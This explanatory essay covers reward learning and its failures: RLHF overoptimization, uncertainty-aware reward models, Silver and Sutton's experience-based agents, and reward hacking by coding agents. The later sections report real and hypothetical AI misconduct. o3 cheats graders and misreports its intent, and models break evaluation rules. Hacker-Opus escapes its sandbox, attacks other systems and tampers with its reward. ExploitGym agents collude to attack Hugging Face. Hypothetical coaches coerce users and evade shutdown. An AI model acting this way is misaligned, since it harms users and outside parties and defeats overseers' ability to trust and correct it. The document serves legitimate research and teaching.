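Chat assistants have to help with almost anything, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a learned reward function is enough for such systems. Developers still train them on one because nobody can write a rule that scores the answer to an arbitrary question. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a network to predict the choices. As Rohin Shah explains in an interview on the podcast TalkRL, a handwritten reward function has to specify the right behavior in every possible situation, whereas a person giving feedback only has to judge particular cases.

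The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has learned to imitate answers written by people. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this for thousands of pairs.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people picked tend to score higher.
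3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting far from its starting point.

### What a comparison reveals

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

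Here y and y′ are two answers to the prompt x, and r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. A gap of 2 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time, and a gap of 4 predicts 98 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. An answer with a high score may therefore still be bad, only better than the alternatives. This is harmless when the assistant only has to choose between answers. But the robot in the off-switch game compared its action with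 doing nothing, which was worth 0, and comparisons don't show which answers are better than doing nothing unless declining to answer is one of the options people judge.

A single comparison also leaves out how strongly someone felt. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference get the same label.

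### Where the evidence stops counting

In the third step, the assistant's policy π is trained to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy it started with and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each answer the trained assistant gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then average over its answers. The policy that maximizes the whole expression is

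π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent of the time, and B scores 2 points higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives B 45 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with β at 0.5 and to 99.7 percent with β at 0.25.

The first two steps of RLHF treat reward as evidence. People's choices are data about what they want, and the reward model is an estimate based on those data. But developers normally freeze the reward model before the third step, and training then treats its output as the objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* describes the agent at this stage as taking predicted rewards for ground truth. Like AlphaZero, the assistant then has a score to maximize and no reason to doubt it, but its score is an estimate that can be wrong, whereas the rules of Go define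 who won.

Part of the problem is that the reward model produces a single number rather than a posterior. It may give an answer 5 points because people judged hundreds of similar answers, or because it is extrapolating to an answer unlike any the raters saw, and the assistant can't distinguish the two cases from the score. The penalty doesn't correct for this, because it depends only on how much the assistant's probabilities have changed. It is the same for a shift towards well-tested answers as for an equally large shift towards untested ones.

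A trained assistant may still apologize and change course when a user objects, if doing so scored well in training, but the objection doesn't change the reward model.

### How far training can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an assistant maximizes an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

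They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged but has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
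- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. The second is back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the assistant will keep adding words long after they stop helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus bell-curve noise that varies as much as quality does. Answers that score 4 points above average will then tend to be about 2 points better than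 average, so a higher score will still usually mean a better answer.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting point worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from that point, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

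An assistant with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, which seems to go against Marklund and colleagues' argument that capable agents make a proxy more dangerous. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they say neither assistant was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They expect their formulas might break down for systems that are.

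Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimize too, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits them well. So a fixed set of comparisons is enough for the problem to occur, even without a separate frozen network.

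Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances of the rounds sum to d. Collecting new comparisons is the closest ordinary RLHF comes to treating reward as evidence throughout, because people judge the answers that the previous reward model rewarded.

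### What 500 times as many comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they argue, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In a simple model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the value of the best rises very slowly as M grows.

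They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score it could produce on 128 new prompts. With the smallest reward models, the rule accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3 percent for a rule based on √M and 57.1 percent for one based on M. Plain log M did almost as well with the smallest models, at 99.0 percent, but significantly worse with the two larger sizes.

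Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The rule also suggests how far to train, since K should grow in step with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, the divergence should grow by only about 2.3 units, and an assistant that moves further risks over-optimizing.

The close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared, while every answer in the test was new to the reward model. The fit is therefore better evidence for the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. Aouad and colleagues selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, and they leave tests with human raters and with actual training of the assistant to later work.

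### Learning what someone wants before helping, or while helping

RLHF first learns the reward from human raters and acts on it later. By the time a user arrives, the assistant can no longer consult the raters, and most of them were never asked about a problem like the user's. An assistance game combines learning and acting, so the assistant can decide what to find out based on what it is about to do.

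Suppose someone asks for a birthday cake for forty people by Saturday. The right cake scores 10, a wrong one scores 6, and each question subtracts 0.5 because it tries the person's patience. An assistant that insists on learning the person's tastes first might ask ten questions, about chocolate, nuts and icing for example, and end up with 10 − 5 = 5. An assistant that starts by calling the bakeries might find that only one can deliver in time and that it has only chocolate and carrot cakes left. If the person is equally likely to want either, guessing scores 8 on average and asking which one they want scores 9.5. Both are better than asking ten questions first, even though the ten questions reveal more about the person's tastes. If the bakery had only chocolate cakes, the assistant would not need to ask anything.

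*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) reports a similar advantage in simulations. An assistant that gave advice while still learning what the other agent wanted did significantly better than systems that first worked out a reward function and then took over the decisions. It did even better when it allowed for the agent's biases. Another benefit of advice is that the person can turn it down.

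The two approaches also measure success differently. Developers usually judge a reward model by how many held-out choices it predicts correctly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues judge an assistant by what they call assistance regret, the gap between the reward the human and the assistant earned together and the reward the best pair of policies would have earned. A mistake about nuts counts against the reward model, but it adds nothing to the regret if no available cake has nuts.

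RLHF may even discourage useful questions. If raters compare single replies, they may well prefer a complete answer that happened to guess right over a question. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games avoid such drawbacks because they account for both the interaction and the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal. But assistance games are much harder to solve, as shown by the assistant that learned to place almost no blocks. And even if developers train a large network in such a game, the network may learn habits that happened to work rather than keep track of its own uncertainty.

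### Keeping the uncertainty

A less drastic remedy is to keep RLHF but estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's scores. A common method is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and treat disagreement between their scores as uncertainty.

Hahami and colleagues work out how training should use such a range of scores. If r varies across the ensemble, they replace it with

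−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the members and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2. The formula gives 1.06 if β is 10, −0.46 if β is 1 and −1.6 if β is 0.25, and it approaches the lowest score, −2, as β shrinks to zero. Averaging the ensemble and trusting only its most pessimistic member, as in the lava robot's worst-case planning, are therefore two ends of the same scale.

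A popular shortcut subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. Here the variance is 2.56, so with β at 0.25 the shortcut gives 1.2 − 5.12, or about −3.9, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure any improvement. It also derives a second formula, with both minus signs removed, in which uncertainty raises the reward, so someone has to choose the cautious version, as with the lava robot.

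All this depends on whether the reported uncertainty is reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating it, two of them ensembles. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores, and a prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. The methods are ranked by a measure that rewards confident predictions when they are right and penalizes them when they are wrong. No method was consistently best. The size of the network, and whether it had already been tuned as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. Larger networks did better, but the gains diminished with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

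The researchers also had to deal with the missing zero point. Two reward models that predict identical choices can give scores that differ by a constant, which looks like disagreement, so they added a training term that keeps scores centered near zero. Hadfield-Menell's first worst-case planner had failed because of the same kind of arbitrary constant. *RewardUQ* penalizes reward models rather than assistants. The researchers trained no assistant, so the paper doesn't show whether better estimates reduce over-optimization.

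Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize individual answers during training. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the assistant writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. In their example, someone asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good short answer 8, but mistakenly gives 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. That raises the average of the four answers to 9, so training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

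Their reward model therefore predicts a range for each answer, and a wide range reduces the answer's influence. The weight is S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and N is the variance implied by the answer's range. An answer counts half as much as it would with no uncertainty if N equals S, and a tenth as much if N is nine times S.

To test the ranges, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in their ratings the reward model explained. Compared with the best earlier method on each of three datasets, the share rose modestly, from 52.7 to 54.3 percent, from 77.0 to 79.4 percent and from 95.5 to 98.5 percent. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they didn't measure this, because they didn't train an assistant in the reported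 experiments. They calibrated the ranges on data like the training data, and they acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the assistant's answers change, which is when over-optimization happens.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trains agents on small grids and simulated walking robots, not on language. It divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a multiple of two kinds of disagreement, one among the agent's own value estimates and one among the people who supplied the rewards. On a grid with three traps that paid a tempting reward, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent entered them 274 times. On a smaller grid, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent.

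The experiment used three simulated annotators instead of people, and they were designed to disagree about the traps. One gave the traps a moderately high reward, and another gave them rewards that varied wildly. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, and the experiment was built to make this true.

### Errors that all raters share

Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If the raters all see the hand from the same misleading angle, they will agree that it succeeded.

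None of these methods would detect the mistake in the ratings. Ten reward models trained on those ratings would all give the hand a high score. If all ten gave it 2, Hahami and colleagues' formula would also give 2 for any β. Pan and colleagues' ranges could be narrow and still contain the ratings in the held-out data, because those ratings include the same mistake. The discounting agent would discount nothing, because there would be no disagreement. More comparisons would increase the reward model's confidence that the hand was doing well.

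The over-optimization experiments also leave out this kind of error, because they treat the gold model's judgment as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The curves show how much an assistant loses when a reward model departs from the ratings, but not any further loss when the ratings depart from what people want. Detecting that further loss requires evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' impression, such as whether the ball leaves the table when the hand goes up.

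## The fitness coach: rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

A sensor on the table could have shown the robot hand's raters that the ball never moved. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want most rewards to come from measurements of that kind. David Silver helped build AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook in which reward defines the goal. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from the results of their actions, and much less from human text and ratings.

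In one of their examples, a user asks a health assistant to "improve my fitness", and the reward function returns a number based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

### Measuring what the advice did

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a person judges an action before seeing its consequences. Raters do this when they pick the better of two answers from a chat assistant. Suppose an expert prefers a conventional exercise plan to an odd-looking one. Training then makes the odd plan less likely, and nobody finds out if it would have done the user twice as much good. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. If the reward depends on the user's measured heart rate, the agent can try the odd plan and learn that it works.

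People can still supply the reward, as long as they report on results. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe is prejudging the cake.

Grounded rewards can mislead too. The boat's score in CoastRunners accurately counted the targets it hit. Silver and Sutton list profit, likes, exam results and power as possible signals, but few people would want an agent to maximize any of these regardless of everything else. Measuring results corrects a rater's mistakes about what will happen, but someone still has to decide which results are worth having.

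### Two levels of reward

Silver had argued in "Reward is enough" that maximizing a single simple signal might produce general intelligence. Silver and Sutton accept that this wouldn't make an agent do what a particular user wants, so they propose using a neural network as the reward function. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, that number might be an exam result. The system adjusts the network using the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are.

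They describe this in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let r_w be a reward function with adjustable weights w, and let π_w be the policy that earns the most of it. Let F(π) be the satisfaction the user reports when the coach follows policy π. The lower level finds π_w, and the upper level looks for the weights that maximize

E[F(π_w)].

A fitness tracker can supply thousands of readings for every comment from the user, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning.

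Singh, Lewis and Barto similarly separated an agent's fitness from the reward it learns from. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say one may view user feedback as "a singular reward function forming the agent's overall objective". On this view, the agent maximizes that function by constructing a second reward for itself.

The proposal therefore combines both views of reward. The working reward r_w may be wrong, and feedback is supposed to "identify and correct any misalignment", so the system treats r_w as an estimate. But it uses the user's reported satisfaction, which is also a signal the agent receives, as the final score. In an assistance game, by contrast, a low rating would be evidence about what the user wants, and the robot could consider whether the user was just having a bad day.

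### An injury and a complaint

Suppose the coach's reward is one point for each thousand steps a day, one for each hour of sleep a night, and one for each beat per minute the user's resting heart rate has fallen. The coach can recommend three plans.

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Fall in heart rate | Reward with equal weights | With the step weight cut to 0.2 | With the sleep weight raised to 8 |
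|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10,000 | 8 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 78 |
| Hard | 18,000 | 7 | 3 | 28 | 13.6 | 77 |
| Rest | 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 10.6 | 83 |

With equal weights, the coach recommends the hard plan. A month later the user has injured a knee but keeps walking on it, so the reward stays at 28. None of the three measurements detects pain. The user rates the coach 2 out of 10, the upper level cuts the weight on steps to 0.2, and the coach switches to the moderate plan.

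The complaint has worked as Silver and Sutton intend, but a rating of 2 doesn't show which weight was wrong. Raising the weight on sleep to 8 would also put the moderate plan ahead of the hard one, but the coach would then tell the user to go to bed. The user would presumably complain again, and after enough complaints the weights might settle at sensible values. Mentioning the knee would help, since the network can take conversation as input. Either way, the coach learns that a plan is harmful only after it has hurt the user, which is tolerable for a sore knee but not for a heart attack.

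### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton concede that their approach increases some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. But they also see safety benefits, because an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware fails or a pandemic changes people's lives, and can notice when its behavior upsets someone.

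Silver and Sutton also expect people to be able to correct a bad reward function gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward well before that point. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone games those goals, and they add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

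Silver made the same argument on Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Steve Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver said that a system meant to support human well-being would respond to people's "distress signals" by changing its mix of rewards. He also said that he didn't want to claim to have the answers, and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

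The paper's last point is that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time, which may slow down AI systems that are improving themselves. This is less reassuring where experience is digital. The paper's example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that generated about a hundred million mathematical proofs by interacting with a proof checker. A coach has to wait for a knee to heal, but with a million users it can learn very quickly what makes them give high ratings.

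### If the coach can influence the reports

How the coach would misuse its influence depends on which version of the proposal its designers build. If reported satisfaction is the agent's overall objective, as in the footnote, the coach gains from anything that raises the rating. It could ask for ratings only after easy days, or hint that a low score will end the program. It will time its requests this way if honest coaching earns an average rating of 7.5 and well-timed requests earn 9.

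If the coach maximizes only r_w, it gains nothing directly from a good rating, but ratings change the weights. Under its current weights, the hard plan earns 28 points a week and the moderate plan 22, so the coach loses 6 points a week if a complaint moves the user to the moderate plan. It therefore gains by telling the user that a sore knee is normal. Everitt and colleagues' grid agent avoided its user for the same reason, so it could keep collecting rocks.

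A coach that counts the reward it will get under its future weights, whatever they are, instead has an incentive to have the user complain about lack of sleep, because with a sleep weight of 8 it could get a reward of 83 a week by recommending rest. It is like the child who asked whichever parent would name the better-paid career.

In Everitt and colleagues' remaining design, the agent plans as if its reward function will never change. A coach built that way has neither motive, but it also has no reason to ask how the knee is. Designers could instead have the coach treat ratings as evidence of the user's well-being, so that it would gain little by engineering them. As Everitt and Hutter showed with the chess agent's sensor, this works only if the coach correctly accounts for how its own behavior distorts the ratings.

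### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will be such agents. He thinks nobody knows how to make them do what users want. A capable enough coach could earn more reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise endlessly, and by stopping anyone from switching it off. It could also strap the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the user's feedback counts towards the reward, the coach could force the user to give good feedback. Similarly, a Spanish tutor could bribe whoever runs the exam.

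He thinks adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help. He imagines a reward function with 100 measurements and an adjustable weight on each, and argues that every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. The upper level would only be choosing a place in a "100-dimensional snake pit". He admits that the paper is vague and that he may have misread it. His argument depends on the agent's power. For a coach that can only give advice, some weights are plainly better than others, as the injured user found.

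Like Russell, Byrnes thinks developers can switch off a misbehaving agent and change its reward only while it is too weak to plan around them. A more capable agent might behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's gradual correction of the paperclip machine would also fail once the machine became that capable.

This is compatible with Byrnes's earlier essay, which argued that agents that plan don't generally aim at the reward signal. He explains in the comments that an agent rewarded when someone presses a button will probably come to want the button pressed. It may seize the button without wanting to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. Similarly, a coach could want its user to say "I'm satisfied" without caring about the reward number in its memory, and that would be enough reason to coerce the user.

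In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that a penalty for lying looks the same to an agent as a penalty for getting caught lying. A user's complaint has this weakness too, since people complain only about what they notice. He thinks the answer may involve rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts work this way, but he doesn't yet have a design for such rewards.

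### Replies in the discussion

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that developers will have to solve reward hacking to build very capable agents, because an agent that cheats on every measure of success won't become good at its job. Byrnes replied that developers can delay the reward. Someone who wants an AI to earn a billion dollars can wait to press the reward button until the money is in the bank and they have checked where it came from. This gets useful work out of an agent that can learn from rare rewards and can't reach the button. But the agent is still working to get the button pressed, and Byrnes compares the arrangement to controlling someone's supply of an addictive drug.

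The commenter answered that an AI able to earn that much could probably seize the button, so if it didn't, its developers must have solved much of the problem or built very good security. Byrnes agreed that it would be a reason for optimism if an AI could take the button and chose not to. For the fitness coach, waiting might mean replacing weekly ratings with a medical exam after a year. That would expose the paint shaker and the bad knee, as long as the coach had no influence over the doctor.

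Another commenter thought that human feedback would prevent the cruder failures. While the coach is weak, any attempt to bully the user brings a bad rating, so it should learn to avoid bullying long before it could succeed. This commenter worried more about values that fit the training rewards but go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compared the argument about bullying to saying that AlphaZero, having learned early that losing its queen is bad, would never discover a queen sacrifice. He also argued that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects mistaken values, because acting on them brings disappointing rewards. The exceptions are actions it can't undo and situations it deliberately avoids.

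The second exception weakens his chess comparison. AlphaZero can examine a queen sacrifice in its search without playing it, whereas a coach that had come to dislike bullying might never try bullying at all. Byrnes himself points out that people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would reward. He accepts that an agent's mistaken values could in theory cancel out the flaws in its reward function, but sees no reason to expect that here.

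A third commenter thought a sympathizer of Silver's would reply that the sketch isn't sufficient but researchers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreparable harm. Byrnes answered that nobody will know whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one. He said it would be a big step in the right direction if Silver called the problem unsolved, and Silver's remarks on the podcast came fairly close.

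### Whose goals?

In the paper, users choose the goals, but Sutton has questioned whether people need to. At a 2023 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it was an unnecessary presumption that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together and that AI agents might too. In a later talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people expect AIs that don't yet exist to be terrible and uncooperative. Byrnes replied that Sutton's own paper contains predictions about such AIs, and that Europeans in the Americas often found it more profitable to break treaties than to keep them.

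If Sutton is right, an agent's goal need not come from a person, so its reward need not be evidence of anyone's wishes. A coach with its own goals would help the user only if it cared about the user or got something in return.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the investment firm Sequoia, describes the company's planned system as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. By September 2026 the company had a valuation of $5 billion and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

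In Go and chess, those methods got their reward from the rules. Silver and Sutton write that such agents never moved on to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards, most of them seemingly ill-defined. The choice of reward may also matter more for a system without pre-training. Byrnes thinks chat assistants are kind to people largely because they first learned to imitate human writing. A superlearner wouldn't have that training, so it would have to learn kindness from its rewards.

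## Coding agents: software that can tell the grader from the task

Unlike a superlearner, a coding agent starts as a language model trained on human writing, so it can usually explain what a programmer who asks for something is likely to want. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, often with verifiable rewards. These come from automatic checks, such as test suites or proof checkers, so they need no human raters or reward model.

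Suppose a user asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The reward is 1 if the function passes three tests and 0 if it doesn't. The tests expect "no" for 2023, "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2025. At least three programs pass:

- One applies the full calendar rule, in which a year that divides by 4 is a leap year unless it ends a century and doesn't divide by 400.
- One checks only whether the year divides by 4, so it gets 2100 wrong.
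- One stores the three answers and returns "no" for every other year, so it gets 2028 wrong.

All three earn a reward of 1, so they are equally good if reward defines the objective. But the request is evidence that they aren't. Anyone who knows what a leap year is can tell that the user didn't want a list of three answers, though the user might forgive the mistake about 2100. A coding agent has the request and can often read the tests too, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had only its score.

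Training reinforces any program that passes the tests. Suppose that on a hard problem an honest attempt passes one time in 20, while a program that stores the answers always passes. If the agent stores the answers in one program out of 21, half of the programs that pass are cheats. Above that rate, training reinforces cheating more than honest work.

### Agents that cheat and know it

METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do, found many such cases in OpenAI's model o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The grader would time the program and compare its output with the correct answer. o3's program searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step the grader needed to time it accurately.

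METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where o3 had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user intended. All of these plans aimed at a high score, so o3 must have been using something besides the score to accept some and reject others. This evidence comes from o3's answers rather than from inside the network, but it suggests that o3 has some idea of what the user wants that is separate from the score.

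Leike and colleagues had hoped that an agent would charitably infer its designers' intentions. On the timing task, o3 inferred them and cheated anyway, so more information about the objective wouldn't have helped.

Clearer instructions didn't help much either. METR added four instructions to another task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions said the work would help scientists and had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR admits this story was contrived enough that o3 may have seen through it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate test of five models, also found that o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to.

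METR found that how often o3 cheated depended heavily on the kind of task. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of software tasks, but in at least 30 percent on a set of AI research tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted o3 to try. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, but knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

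o3 received no reward during these tests, and its scores did not change its network. METR therefore treats the cheating as something o3 learned in training and carried over to tasks that looked similar.

Newer models give less consistent answers about what they did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security tasks in which they must find a flag, a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, while following a set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked broke the rules at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks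 may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

That is plausible for tasks that tell a model to break into things. Ordinary programming has unclear cases too. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating when an agent uses information that it was not meant to have in the test and would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. An agent that looks up a published fix for a bug has to guess whether that counts. But AISI also saw models reason about whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

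### What models learn from tests they can cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with public ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

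The experiment used hard competitive programming problems, with three loopholes left in the grader. A program could return an object that made every equality check succeed. It could exit with the success code before the tests ran. Or it could rewrite the test report to show "passed". Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as setting out the reasoning in the required format. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them.

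All four models, which had between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, learned to use them anyway under most training settings. Training reinforced the behavior that earned reward, even though it conflicted with the request.

The wider misbehavior varied across models and tests. One of these models framed a colleague in 27 percent of the runs that gave it the chance. Another, which had learned about the loopholes from made-up articles instead of the prompt, did so in 65 percent. On most other tests the rates were a few percent, and some models hardly changed.

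Anthropic's paper also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. If the user in the leap-year example had written "anything that passes the tests is fine", storing the answers would have been a fair response. Reinforcing that response would then teach the model a trick without teaching it to act against what people ask. The prompt changes the request to match the faulty reward function, which stays the same. Anthropic reported that misbehavior spread much less under such prompts, even though the models still cheated.

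Golechha and colleagues trained their smallest model six times to check this, once with the ordinary prompt and five times with an added line. Some of the lines asked the model to cheat or said that cheating was okay, and others forbade it. The model learned to cheat every time, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. On two of the tests, the most misbehavior occurred in runs with an added line. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because the researchers call their results less clear than Anthropic's and later suspected that a penalty in these runs for drifting from the starting model had reduced misbehavior.

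A larger experiment at Anthropic had a more uniform result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

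Hacker-Opus appeared to behave properly when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would have scored well. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. They conclude that it seeks reward only on its current task.

### A grader that didn't exist

Qi and colleagues modeled some of their simulations on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which each agent had to obtain a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI looking into why, and METR's *Brief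 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use couldn't produce the flag. Within hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the correct one for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained another way. For the next few days they looked for a way around this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped that records of other runs would reveal how the grader worked. Finding legitimate solutions seems to have mattered less.

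As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check. An agent that submitted the calculated flag would have received full marks.

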